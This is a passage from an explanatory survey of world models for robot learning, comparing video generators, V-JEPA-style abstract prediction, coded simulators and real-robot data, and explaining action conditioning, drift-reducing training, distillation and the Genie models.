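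Zhou and colleagues also found that the policy got nearly the whole benefit without a finished video. They stopped generating the imagined video after the first of ten steps, when the future frames given to the network were still pure noise, and let the policy act on the network's internal state at that point. The other nine steps, which produce the picture, added at most 1.8 points. This casts doubt on the idea that fidelity is what counts, because the policy gained from a network trained to predict video, and it hardly mattered whether the network ever produced a sharp frame.

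Accurate prediction does seem to matter. In *GreenWAM* (2026), a world action model succeeded in 85% of unfamiliar simulated scenes when its imagined video was most accurate and in 27% when it was least accurate. Part of that gap is probably because some scenes are hard both to predict and to act in. The link was weaker but still present when the researchers measured accuracy over only the first 100 steps, before most failures could have affected it. This kind of accuracy is closer to interaction fidelity than to visual fidelity. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that good-looking video does not guarantee success at tasks.

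### Physical laws or familiar cases

The main objection to the video approach is that a network can predict its training footage well without learning the laws behind it. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They programmed a simple two-dimensional world, whose laws they therefore knew exactly, in which balls roll at constant speed, collide and fall. They then trained video generators of several sizes on up to millions of clips from it.

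For speeds and sizes within the training range, errors became tiny as the models and the data grew. Outside that range errors stayed large, and more data of the same kind did not help. When a generator trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some right, had to continue a clip of a slow ball rolling right, the ball sometimes reversed direction. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training case, matching it by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

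The same study contains the best reply to the objection. In a richer world with several kinds of objects, the researchers varied how many combinations of objects appeared in the training clips, then tested the model on new combinations. People judged 67% of the generated clips physically wrong when training covered 6 combinations, and 10% when it covered 60. Internet video covers an enormous range of speeds, sizes and combinations. If nearly every scene a robot encounters is a new mixture of familiar parts, a model that has learned no general law may still predict well enough.

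Later tests on real footage suggest that the range is not yet wide enough, or that a wide range is not sufficient. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed real events involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnetism, and compared what happened with the continuations that video generators produced. All the models, including Sora, scored poorly on physical understanding, and their scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Three members of that team also worked on the more optimistic zero-shot study of Veo 3. The models they tested are now old, but in a 2026 test by Cai and colleagues that used paired prompts, the best generator still passed only about half of the checks. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) found that a hundredfold increase in footage taught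 a model to render people's hands well, but the objects in them much less well.

### What watching cannot settle

Even a network that predicted its footage perfectly would face another difficulty, because people in videos act for reasons that the camera does not always record.

Suppose we have 200 clips of people opening jars. Half the lids are tight and half are loose, but they look the same. The people can feel the difference, and those with a tight lid usually fetch a rubber cloth to grip it.

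| | Bare hand | With a cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Loose lid | 81 of 90 open | 10 of 10 open |
| Tight lid | 2 of 10 open | 54 of 90 open |
| All lids | 83 of 100 open | 64 of 100 open |

The cloth helps with loose lids (100% against 90%) and with tight ones (60% against 20%). But a network that sees only the clips learns the bottom row, in which jars open less often when somebody uses a cloth. Now suppose a robot decides about the cloth without knowing how tight the lid is. Half of its jars are tight whatever it does, so the true chances are:

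- bare hand: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%
- cloth: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

Statisticians call this confounding, because a hidden cause, the tightness of the lid, affects both the action and the result. The network has learned P(opens | cloth), which is 64%, but the robot needs P(opens | do(cloth)), which is 80%. A robot that planned with the network would not use the cloth.

More footage of the same kind would not correct the mistake. In another possible world, all lids are equally tight, people pick up the cloth at random, and the cloth slips, so jars open 83% of the time without it and 64% with it. Clips from that world would look the same as clips from the first, where the cloth helps. A bigger model trained on a million clips would only estimate these two percentages more precisely.

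Real footage often contains more clues than this. People strain, their knuckles whiten, and many try with a bare hand before they fetch the cloth, so a good enough network may infer that the lid is tight. A policy that imitates people is also safer than one that plans, because it will tend to reach for the cloth in the situations where people did. The problem is worst when an agent uses the network to compare actions that people would not have taken in its place, as planning and trial-and-error practice require.

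A robot can solve this problem by acting. If it tried to open 100 jars and tossed a coin each time to decide whether to use the cloth, it would open about 40 of 50 with the cloth and 27 or 28 of 50 without it, which is enough to show that the cloth helps. As the advocates of video promise, this takes little data, but the data come from randomized choices, which demonstrations by skilled operators usually do not include.

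## The case for other routes: abstract prediction, coded simulators and real-robot data

Advocates of video generators and of generated interactive worlds agree that a network should learn to produce pictures of what happens next. Yann LeCun instead wants networks to predict a more abstract description of the scene. Other researchers would have a program keep track of the world and use a neural network mainly to draw it. Others would rather collect data from real robots, because every artificial world gets some of the physics wrong.

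### Prediction without pictures

LeCun spent more than a decade on systems that learn by predicting video, but in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he opposes predicting it pixel by pixel. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Nobody can list all possible video frames like this, and much of what determines the next frame does not appear in the earlier ones.

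Suppose a camera films a hand pushing a cup in front of a window, with a tree outside. The cup's path depends on a few facts about the push and the table, while the positions of the leaves depend on gusts of wind that the camera cannot record. In an image 256 pixels square, a cup that takes up 30 by 30 pixels covers about 1.4% of the area. A network trained to predict every pixel is therefore trained mostly on details that do not matter to the robot, some of which nobody could predict.

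LeCun compares good prediction to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume and ignores the position of every molecule. He wants a network to find such a description for itself. His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large one at Meta, with LeCun among the authors:

1. They cut a video clip into small blocks and hide many of them.
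2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called representations.
3. A predictor receives these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have found.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

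Training minimises ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predictor's output and the encoding of the whole clip. Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, Δ is the positions of the missing blocks, E and Ē are the two encoders, and P is the predictor.

The system can meet this objective without learning anything. If the encoders turn every clip into the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues make Ē a slowly moving average of past versions of E, and do not let training adjust Ē directly to suit the predictor.

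NVIDIA's DreamZero controls real robots with a network built on a modern video generator. LeCun therefore went too far when he told an audience at the RAISE summit that the idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). A modern video generator only has to produce one plausible future at a time, so it does not need a probability for every possible frame. LeCun's claim that generative models waste effort has more support. Zhou and colleagues found that a robot policy that predicts the future gains almost nothing from completing the predicted image.

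An abstract representation can, however, be larger than the frame it describes. V-JEPA 2 represents a frame as a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all, while the frame itself has about 197,000 colour values. Any saving has to come from which facts the numbers encode and from not drawing the frame.

### How V-JEPA 2 plans

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, without any actions. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This predictor takes the representation of the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and outputs the representation of the next frame. To make the arm move a cup, the operator supplies a photograph of the result. The system then searches for a good movement:

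1. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal representation, z_goal.
2. The planner draws 800 random movements, and the predictor estimates the representation that would follow each one.
3. The planner scores each movement by the distance between the predicted representation and z_goal.
4. It keeps the movements with the smallest distances and draws new ones similar to them. It does this for ten rounds.
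5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

Looking again and replanning after every movement makes up for some of the predictor's errors. In one test the arm had to move 10 centimetres, but the planner's lowest score was for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction. After a movement like that, the next plan starts from the new position and can cover part of the remaining distance.

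Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset from which they took their 62 hours. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
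| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though placing a cup includes grasping it. This is possibly because the operator supplied three photographs for the longer task, including one of the gripper holding the cup. With so few trials, chance could also have played a part. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the predictor has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

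In one of the laboratories, the V-JEPA 2 researchers also ran the same search with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator they had adapted to accept arm movements. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. Cosmos failed to pick up and place a cup or a box in ten attempts at each. Video models have become much faster since 2025, so the gap in speed is probably smaller now.

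Two papers from late 2026 build on this work. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) uses the V-JEPA 2 encoder but replaces the distance to the goal with a learned score, and fine-tunes the system on 200 recordings from the test arm. In 100 trials across five tasks, the arm succeeded 85 times with the new score and 60 times with the old distance. It succeeded 94 times when the operator typed an instruction instead of supplying a photograph. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the encoder, the predictor and a policy together. Its success rate on planning tasks with a lot of contact was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs.

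For *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings that include the robots' actions, from 12 kinds of robot. The error fell so regularly as computing increased that a curve fitted to the smaller models accurately predicted the errors of the two largest. In simulated kitchens, the models learned to move the arm to a position after about 10²⁰ calculations, but it took about 10²², a hundred times as many, to learn how objects respond well enough to push one towards a target. An and colleagues found a similar difference in video models, which followed the robot's commands much better than they predicted the motion of the objects.

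On a real arm, the largest version grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. It worked from one photograph of the final result, which is harder than working from three photographs, as V-JEPA 2 did.

LeCun agrees with the advocates of interactive worlds that a model should predict the results of actions, but they disagree about whether it should return a picture. One possible reply to LeCun is that details can matter, as they do in Yang's example of an agent that has to click in the right place on a screen. An encoder that keeps what is easy to predict may drop something useful, such as a stove's warning light that comes on unpredictably.

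Pictures have practical advantages too. Any agent with a camera can practise in a world that outputs frames, whereas an agent that practises on V-JEPA's predictions has to use the same encoder. People can also watch generated frames and notice errors, such as a cup hanging in the air. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate decoder before they could watch what their model predicted.

### Worlds written as code

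The program in a coded simulator stores the position of every object, so a cup that rolls behind a teapot is still there a thousand steps later. Simulators also run fast, and one computer can run many copies of a scene at once. But their images have usually looked artificial.

Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGarten*, keep the program and hand the drawing to a neural network. Each step works like this:

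1. The agent chooses an action, for example to push a panel across a doorway.
2. A game engine updates the positions of all the objects.
3. The engine outputs a rough map of the visible surfaces, showing how far away they are or which way they face.
4. A neural renderer, adapted from a later version of Cosmos, turns the map into a realistic frame. It takes colours and materials from a reference picture and from its own recent frames.
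5. The agent receives the frame and nothing else.

AgentGarten's engine never uses the rendered frame, so if the renderer draws a cup in the wrong place, the cup's stored position does not change and the next map is correct. The wrong picture can still mislead an agent into choosing a bad action. In a fully learned world, each new frame depends on earlier generated frames, so a mistake can last or grow.

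To test whether agents could learn in these worlds, Chi and colleagues repeated a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The new agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, saw only rendered frames and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they wrote notes on what had worked, and the agents in the next round read them. By round 4, the hiders were building shelters out of panels, and by round 10, the seekers were using a ramp to climb over walls. OpenAI's agents had needed about 25 million games to learn to build shelters and about 100 million to learn to use ramps.

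Those numbers don't show how much better the new worlds are for learning. Chi and colleagues warn against reading them as a ratio, because OpenAI's agents started from nothing, while GPT-6 Astra already knew what ramps and shelters are for. The new agents also stored everything they learned in notes, without changing their networks. The experiment therefore shows that a capable agent can work out how to act in such a world, but not that a robot policy could learn to move there.

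The same method gave mixed but mostly rising scores in four other worlds. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. An agent driving a wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. Each score came from a single attempt, so luck could explain part of the change.

The renderer receives only the shapes that the engine outputs. A smooth wheel looks the same on the map whether it spins or stands still, so the renderer cannot show the difference, and an agent cannot learn a task that depends on it. Chi and colleagues also built their worlds one at a time, with the help of AI agents that write code. They expect that generating many more will be easy, but that it will be harder to check whether an agent can solve the task from what it sees, whether careless strategies fail, and whether what it learns carries over.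 Anyone who wants a curriculum from Genie's worlds has to solve the same problem.

### From a real task to a simulation and back

A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real table. Suppose a cup stands 10 centimetres from the edge and a robot learns in simulation to push it 8 centimetres. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.3, but the real table's is 0.2. Sliding distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, so the same push moves the cup 8 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 12 centimetres, and it falls.

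Engineers commonly deal with this by varying the friction during training, for example between 0.2 and 0.4. The robot then has to find a push that is safe on the most slippery table. If it makes only one push, it can send the cup at most 6.7 centimetres at a friction of 0.3. It can do better by pushing gently, watching how far the cup slides, and pushing again. The method works for anything the programmer thinks to vary, but it doesn't help with a cable that bends in a way the simulator can't represent.

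World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system meant to build simulations that start closer to reality. The company had acquired SceniX, a robotics and simulation firm, a week earlier. The system records the robot, the objects and demonstrations of a real task, and reconstructs them as a simulation. Engineers check the simulation by running the same sequence of movements there and in the real world and comparing the results. They then vary the lighting, clutter, object positions and physics, train a policy on thousands of variations, and put it on the real robot.

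World Labs trained policies for five tasks this way without real training data. The robots routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged in cables, moved test tubes, and picked single markers and pencils out of a pile. On each task, the robot worked for an hour without help. The cable results are impressive because simulators have long handled cables badly. But World Labs chose the tasks, and each simulation began with a recording of the task the robot would later do. A household robot would have to handle objects that nobody had recorded.

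The company also used a simulation to test how well policies could hand a cube from one robot arm to the other. It ran each policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on real hardware, and the policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality. If that holds for other tasks, developers could discard most of their bad policies without running them on a robot.

Advocates of learned worlds can reply that simulators remain expensive to build and that programmers still have to find the right equations for cloth, food and cables, whereas a video model can learn from footage how a towel folds. This is a strong point in principle, but learned models make most of their mistakes in predicting how objects respond. The two approaches are also moving closer together. Chi and colleagues use a video generator to draw their worlds, and World Labs uses generative models to build its simulations.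 Both keep written rules for the parts where an error would do the most damage.

### Data from real robots

The main argument for collecting data from real robots is that real objects always behave correctly. A real table has the right friction, and a real cable bends as cables do. Sutton dismisses synthetic data for a similar reason. He would like robots to learn by trial and error, but most robot-learning groups instead pay people to control robots remotely and train a policy to imitate the operators.

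Imitation needs many recordings because small mistakes add up. Suppose a task takes 100 small movements and the robot slips on 1% of them. If it has seen only flawless demonstrations, a slip leaves it in a position it has never seen, and it may not recover. If it never recovers, it finishes the task 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. If people also record how to recover from slips, and the robot learns to correct nine out of ten, its success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Developers can use the robot's failures to decide which recoveries to record next, so a company with many robots at work can keep finding and filling gaps.

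In Ye and colleagues' tests of DreamZero, the vision-language-action models made almost no progress in new places unless they had already been trained on recordings from other robots. Zholus and colleagues found that their largest models had learned nearly all they could from their recordings, and concluded that further progress would probably require more data and greater variety, as well as bigger networks.

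Their tests also show why variety matters. They ran π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model, on the same real tasks as their own system. π0.5 moved objects to a new place in 53% of trials but never lifted them when asked. A robot that can move an object can lift it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed because its training recordings mostly showed objects being moved and rarely included the instruction "lift".

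More robot data does not always produce a better model. Octo learned from over a million robot recordings but did worse than V-JEPA 2 on nearly every task that involved an object. V-JEPA 2 learned from only 23,000 robot recordings, along with a million hours of ordinary video.

Robot data is expensive, but not prohibitively so. If an operator can keep a robot busy for 1,000 hours a year, one person could record the 6,692 hours that Zholus and colleagues gathered from public sources in less than seven years. A thousand operators could record a million hours in one year. At $30 an hour and 2,000 paid hours each, their wages would come to $60 million, a small part of the $1.1 billion that Silver's company raised. Robots, repairs and buildings would cost extra. Variety is harder to get, since a thousand operators in one warehouse would mostly record the same tables.

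Advocates of artificial worlds stress these costs. Yang argues that the price of each trial is what holds robots back. Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks world models are most useful as a faster and cheaper way to develop capable robots, according to ABC News. World Labs adds that, with real robots, people have to reset the objects after every attempt and can only stage what is safe. Simulated data is also easier to produce in bulk. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), which is unrelated to Google's Genie, offers more than 10,000 hours of simulated data and reports that this data could replace real data under controlled conditions.

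Simulated and real-robot data work well together. In NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* project, robots trained on simulated data did better after developers added a small amount of real data.

Learned worlds also need real recordings, because a model has to learn from real examples what happens when a gripper closes on a cup. But they can use failed attempts, which developers often remove from imitation data because the policy would learn to copy the mistakes. A model that predicts the results of actions can learn as much from a dropped cup as from a successful grasp. V-JEPA 2 learned from both successes and failures, without labels distinguishing them.

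## How a video model is made to respond to actions

Most interactive world models begin as video generators, so the two approaches may not be rivals. Genie 4 builds on Google's Gemini Omni. *GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, into a world where a person can operate a robot. To convert a generator like this, developers have to make it produce frames in order, accept actions, stay stable when it works from its own earlier frames, and run fast enough for an agent to use.

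### Frames in order

A typical generator starts with a whole clip of noise and cleans up all the frames together. Its network uses attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the clip draw on every other part, including later frames. Engineers convert it by blocking attention to anything later, so that the model builds the clip as a chain:

p(x₁, ..., x_N) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × ... × p(x_N | x₁, ..., x_{N−1})

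Engineers call this causal attention, but "causal" refers only to the order of time, not to cause and effect.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, measured how much the change shortens the wait. Their whole-clip model took 219 seconds to make 128 frames, and none could be seen until all were finished. The converted model showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then ran at 9.4 frames a second. Part of the speed comes from a cache that stores the model's calculations about past frames, so it doesn't repeat them for each new one.

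Many models generate a few frames at a time. GeniWorld makes 12 at once, or half a second of video at 24 frames a second, and it needs the robot's movements for that half second in advance. Many robot policies, such as DreamZero, already commit to short stretches of movement. But an empty cup that starts sliding at one metre a second, 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, takes only about 0.12 seconds to go over the edge, so it could fall before the agent sees it move.

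Some video models compromise by removing part of the noise from later frames before they show the current one. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes controls sluggish, because the model has already partly generated the next frames when the user acts.

### Actions as numbers and as pictures

The simplest way to feed in an action is as a list of numbers, such as the position and angle of a robot's gripper. The network then has to work out where in the picture those numbers apply. GeniWorld makes this easier by drawing the action:

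1. A program applies the commanded movements to a geometric model of the robot.
2. It draws the moving arms from the camera's viewpoint, without any objects or background.
3. The video generator's own encoder compresses the drawing.
4. The network receives the compressed drawing together with the noisy video, lined up so that each patch of one matches the same patch of the other.
5. The network generates the scene, including whatever the arms touch.

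Gu and colleagues barely changed the generator to do this. They widened its first layer, copied the old weights, and gave the new weights small starting values so that training would not disturb what the model had learned from ordinary video.

The researchers trained the model on 2,250 simulated recordings of two-armed tasks on a clean table, then tested it on 250 recordings with new objects, layouts and backgrounds. They scored the results by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how much a set of generated clips differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The model scored 20 when it received actions as drawings and 54 when it received them as numbers.

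Some of that gain probably comes from the arms, since the drawing already shows where they should be. An and colleagues found that a drawing of the robot's motion reduced error in the robot's position far more than error in the objects' motion.

Gu and colleagues also used GeniWorld to make training data for four real-robot tasks: moving a bowl, folding a towel, placing a mug and putting a marker in a drawer. They collected 25 real demonstrations of each. They edited the starting images to add clutter or change the objects, and either replayed recorded movements in the model or had people operate the robot inside it. This produced 130 more demonstrations per task. A policy trained on the real demonstrations alone succeeded in 40.8% of 400 real trials, and one trained on both the real and generated demonstrations succeeded in 69.0%.

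The improvement was largest with objects absent from the real demonstrations (from 30.0% to 70.0%) and smallest in the familiar setting (from 72.5% to 80.0%). The researchers did not train a policy on 155 real demonstrations per task, so the experiment does not show how useful generated demonstrations are compared with real ones. The policy learned by imitation and did not practise in the model.

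A model may accept an action and then largely ignore it. Genie 2, which takes key presses, reduces this problem with a technique called classifier-free guidance, according to Parker-Holder and colleagues. The network makes one prediction with the action and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

output = without + w × (with − without)

Suppose characters in the training videos usually run to the right, so that without an action the model predicts a movement of 2 pixels to the right. With the left key pressed, it predicts 1 pixel to the left. If the guidance weight w is 3, the output is 2 + 3 × (−1 − 2) = −7, or 7 pixels to the left. The key now has an obvious effect, but the size of that effect depends on w. The exaggerated movement is fine for a player who wants responsive controls, but a robot learning how hard to push needs the correct distance.

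### Learning actions from unlabelled video

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn its own set of actions from videos that do not show which buttons the players pressed. The researchers started with more than 200,000 hours of public gaming videos and kept 30,000 hours from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps.

The system, now known as Genie 1, has three parts:

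| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Video tokenizer | Video frames | About 920 tokens per frame, each one of 1,024 possible codes |
| Latent action model | All frames so far and the next frame | One of 8 codes for the change between the last two frames |
| Dynamics model | Tokens of past frames and the action codes | Tokens of the next frame |

The tokenizer compresses the pictures into tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. The latent action model is the new idea. Its actions are "latent" because nobody observes them directly. During training, an encoder receives the next frame and selects one of the 8 codes. A decoder then has to reconstruct that frame from only the earlier frames and the code. The earlier frames already show the scenery and the character, so the code is best used to convey what can't be predicted from them, such as whether the character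 went left or jumped.

The dynamics model learns by filling in missing tokens. In training, the researchers hid at least half of the tokens at random. To generate a frame, the model starts with none of that frame's tokens and fills them in over 25 passes.

To play, a person supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7 at each step. This number replaces the encoder's code, so the system no longer needs the encoder. Players have to work out what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that its effect stayed the same from one picture to the next. A smaller model, trained on robot videos without the robots' commands, learned codes for moving the arm up, down and left.

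Two experiments tested whether the codes capture actions. In the first, the researchers regenerated real clips using either the codes inferred from them or random codes, and measured how much worse the random codes did. The gap was 1.91 decibels in the final design, but only 1.33 in a version whose action model read compressed tokens instead of pixels. That version had a slightly better FVD on the game videos (38.8 against 40.1), so a designer who looked only at picture quality would have chosen it even though it responded less to its controls.

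The second experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that the system had almost certainly never seen. The latent action model labelled videos of expert play with codes, and a policy learned to predict the code from the picture. After the researchers matched codes to buttons using only 200 labelled examples, the policy did as well as one trained on the experts' real button presses.

This method has a weakness when the result of an action depends on something the camera can't see, because the encoder uses the outcome to choose a code. Suppose one video shows a light push on an empty cup and another shows a hard push on a full one, and both cups slide 4 centimetres. If the hands look alike, the encoder will probably give both pushes the same code, in effect "the cup slides 4 centimetres". An agent that picks this code will move the cup 4 centimetres every time and never learn that weight matters.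 The problem is much smaller in a platform game, where a button does nearly the same thing each time it is pressed.

Developers can avoid inferring actions by using real ones. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), an open reproduction of Genie, includes a version that takes the agent's actual actions as input. This version needs recordings that include actions, as do GeniWorld and the other robot models. Latent actions help developers use ordinary video, but a robot still needs labelled data to connect the latent codes to its motors.

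### Training against drift

A model that generates frames in order soon has to base new frames on its own earlier ones, including their mistakes. If each frame enlarges the existing error by 1%, then at 24 frames a second the error will be 11 times as large after ten seconds and more than a million times as large after a minute, by which time the picture will be unrecognizable.

In the usual training method, teacher forcing, a model always predicts the next frame from real past frames, but during generation it must predict from frames it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) reduced its effects by adding a different, random amount of noise to each frame during training, so that the network learns to predict from partly unreliable past frames. During generation, the system labels the network's own past frames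 as slightly noisy, so the network relies on them less.

Chen and colleagues trained a small network this way on videos of Minecraft and of simple three-dimensional mazes. Its videos stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of the training clips, while videos from two networks of the same design trained in other ways soon broke down. Using the method, a real robot succeeded in swapping an apple and an orange 80% of the time, and 76% of the time when the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera. A next-frame model succeeded 48% of the time under those conditions. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, uses a version of the same idea.

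Random noise is only a rough stand-in for a model's real mistakes, however. A sharp picture of a cup in the wrong place has no noise in it at all. Huang and colleagues add that treating the past as noisy makes a scene less consistent over time. Their method, self forcing, instead trains the model on its own output:

1. The model generates a whole clip, building each part on the parts it has already generated, just as it will in use.
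2. One network estimates how to change the clip to make it more like real video. A second, which keeps learning from the model's clips, estimates how to make it more like the model's usual output.
3. The difference between the two estimates shows how the model's clips depart from real ones, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

Training reduces the divergence D_KL(p_model ‖ p_real) between the distributions of generated and real clips, after adding the same amount of noise to both. The important change is that training evaluates whole clips, including the model's accumulated mistakes, instead of one frame at a time. Generating clips during training is slow, so Huang and colleagues start from an already trained model, use only a few cleaning steps, and correct just one of those steps in each part of the clip. The resulting model ran at 17 frames a second on one Nvidia H100, and its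 quality matched or beat that of much slower models.

Self forcing saves memory by treating the earlier parts of a clip as fixed while it corrects a later one. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that the training signal for each part therefore comes only from that part's own calculation. The model learns to cope with an early mistake, but gets no direct signal about how that mistake spoiled later frames. *Light Forcing* (2026) describes other successors that address clip length, weak motion and drifting colours. *Generative Augmented Reality* (2025) reports that one of them, Self-Forcing++, reaches clips of about a minute, and that another, LongLive, lets a user change the prompt while the video runs.

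These methods make a generated world last longer, but do much less to make it respond correctly. The two scoring networks in self forcing score how closely a clip resembles real video. A clip in which a cup slides 4 centimetres resembles real video whether the hand pushed gently or hard. Training therefore won't correct a cup that slides the wrong distance for the push unless the scoring networks also receive the action and have learned from recordings in which different actions lead to different results. Huang and colleagues gave their model a text prompt and no actions. GeniWorld's developers, by contrast, trained it first on real past frames and then on its own predictions, with the drawn action as input throughout.

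### Fewer cleaning steps

An agent that acts 24 times a second needs a new frame every 42 milliseconds. A video generator that removes noise in 50 steps would have less than a millisecond for each step. Developers therefore use distillation, training a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what a slow one does in many. Yin and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to 4, which is now common.

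Distillation produces blurry frames when the slow model generates whole clips and the fast one works frame by frame. The slow model uses later frames when it cleans up frame 10, so from the same noisy frame 10 it may draw a cup on the left in one clip and on the right in another. The fast model can't see the later frames, so it learns something like the average of the two, which is blurry. *Causal Forcing* attributes the problem to breaking a mathematical requirement that each noisy frame lead to a single clean one. A slow model that works frame by frame meets this requirement, so developers can avoid the blur by converting the slow model to work that way before distilling it.

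When Gu and colleagues cut GeniWorld from 50 steps to 5, it ran about ten times as fast and its FVD worsened by about 2%. The same cut worsened FVD by about 22% in the version that took actions as numbers. A likely reason is that the drawing already shows where the arms go, so the network has less to work out. With 5 steps, GeniWorld responded to an operator at about 8 hertz on an Nvidia H20, a less powerful chip than the H100. However, FVD compares clips as a whole, so a 2% change is weak evidence about whether a drawer still opens when the robot pulls the handle.

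### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's four Genie models show what the conversion has achieved so far.

| | Starting input | Resolution | Speed | Duration | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 (February 2024) | Image | 160 × 90 | About 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames | 8 learned codes |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | Image | 360p | Real time only in a reduced version | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | Keyboard and mouse |
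| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Text | 720p | 24 frames a second | A few minutes | Navigation, typed events |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or image | Not announced | Real time | Around a minute | Navigation, live text prompts |

Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* gives the resolution of Genie 2, and the other figures come from Google DeepMind. The number of pixels generated per second grew about 1,500-fold in the 18 months between Genie 1 and Genie 3, but the range of things an agent can do in these worlds grew much less. A typed request can change a Genie 3 world, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that the agent does not necessarily make the change itself.

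Google DeepMind lists around a minute of continuous interaction among Genie 4's limitations. Gangwar, writing for Android Authority, reports that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The two figures may measure different things, since a scene could stay consistent for longer than a user can act in it.

Google DeepMind also warns that details and hidden objects can change over time, especially in long sessions, after several changes to the prompt, or as the user moves around. These changes matter more to an agent than to a viewer. If an agent has to fetch a cup from another room and the cup has vanished when it gets there, it fails even if it did everything right. If this happens often, the agent will learn that remembering where things are doesn't help.

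A longer memory would help, but the model then has to take more of the past into account for each new frame. Genie 3's visual memory reached back about a minute, which is 1,440 frames at 24 frames a second, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe searching this growing history several times a second as one of the main difficulties in building it. Huang and colleagues limit this work by discarding the oldest frames from the cache, so the model loses anything it saw only in those frames.

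Google DeepMind also lists interaction among several agents as a weakness. For now, this rules out a good source of new tasks, competition between agents. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, each side had to keep learning because the other side did, and a world that can't accurately model several independent agents can't support that. Google DeepMind has tried single agents in its worlds, most recently SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3.

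### How many steps an agent can take

Real-time generation is fast enough for one person, but an agent that learns by trial and error may need many millions of steps. Suppose a learned world runs at 15 steps a second on one graphics chip, slightly slower than Huang and colleagues' model. An agent that needs 100 million steps would then take:

100,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.7 million seconds ≈ 77 days

With a copy of the agent on each of 1,000 chips, the same practice takes about 1 hour and 51 minutes. It costs about $5,600 either way, assuming $3 per chip-hour and excluding the cost of running the policy and the reward model. A well-funded laboratory can easily afford that.

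Some skills need far more practice. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters over 25 million games. Even at 100 steps a game, that is 2.5 billion steps, which would take nearly two days on the 1,000 chips and cost about $140,000. Adding chips also doesn't lengthen the experience of any one copy of the agent. During the 100 million steps, each copy gets 100,000 steps, or less than two hours in its world, and the Genie 4 limit would split that time into pieces of about a minute.

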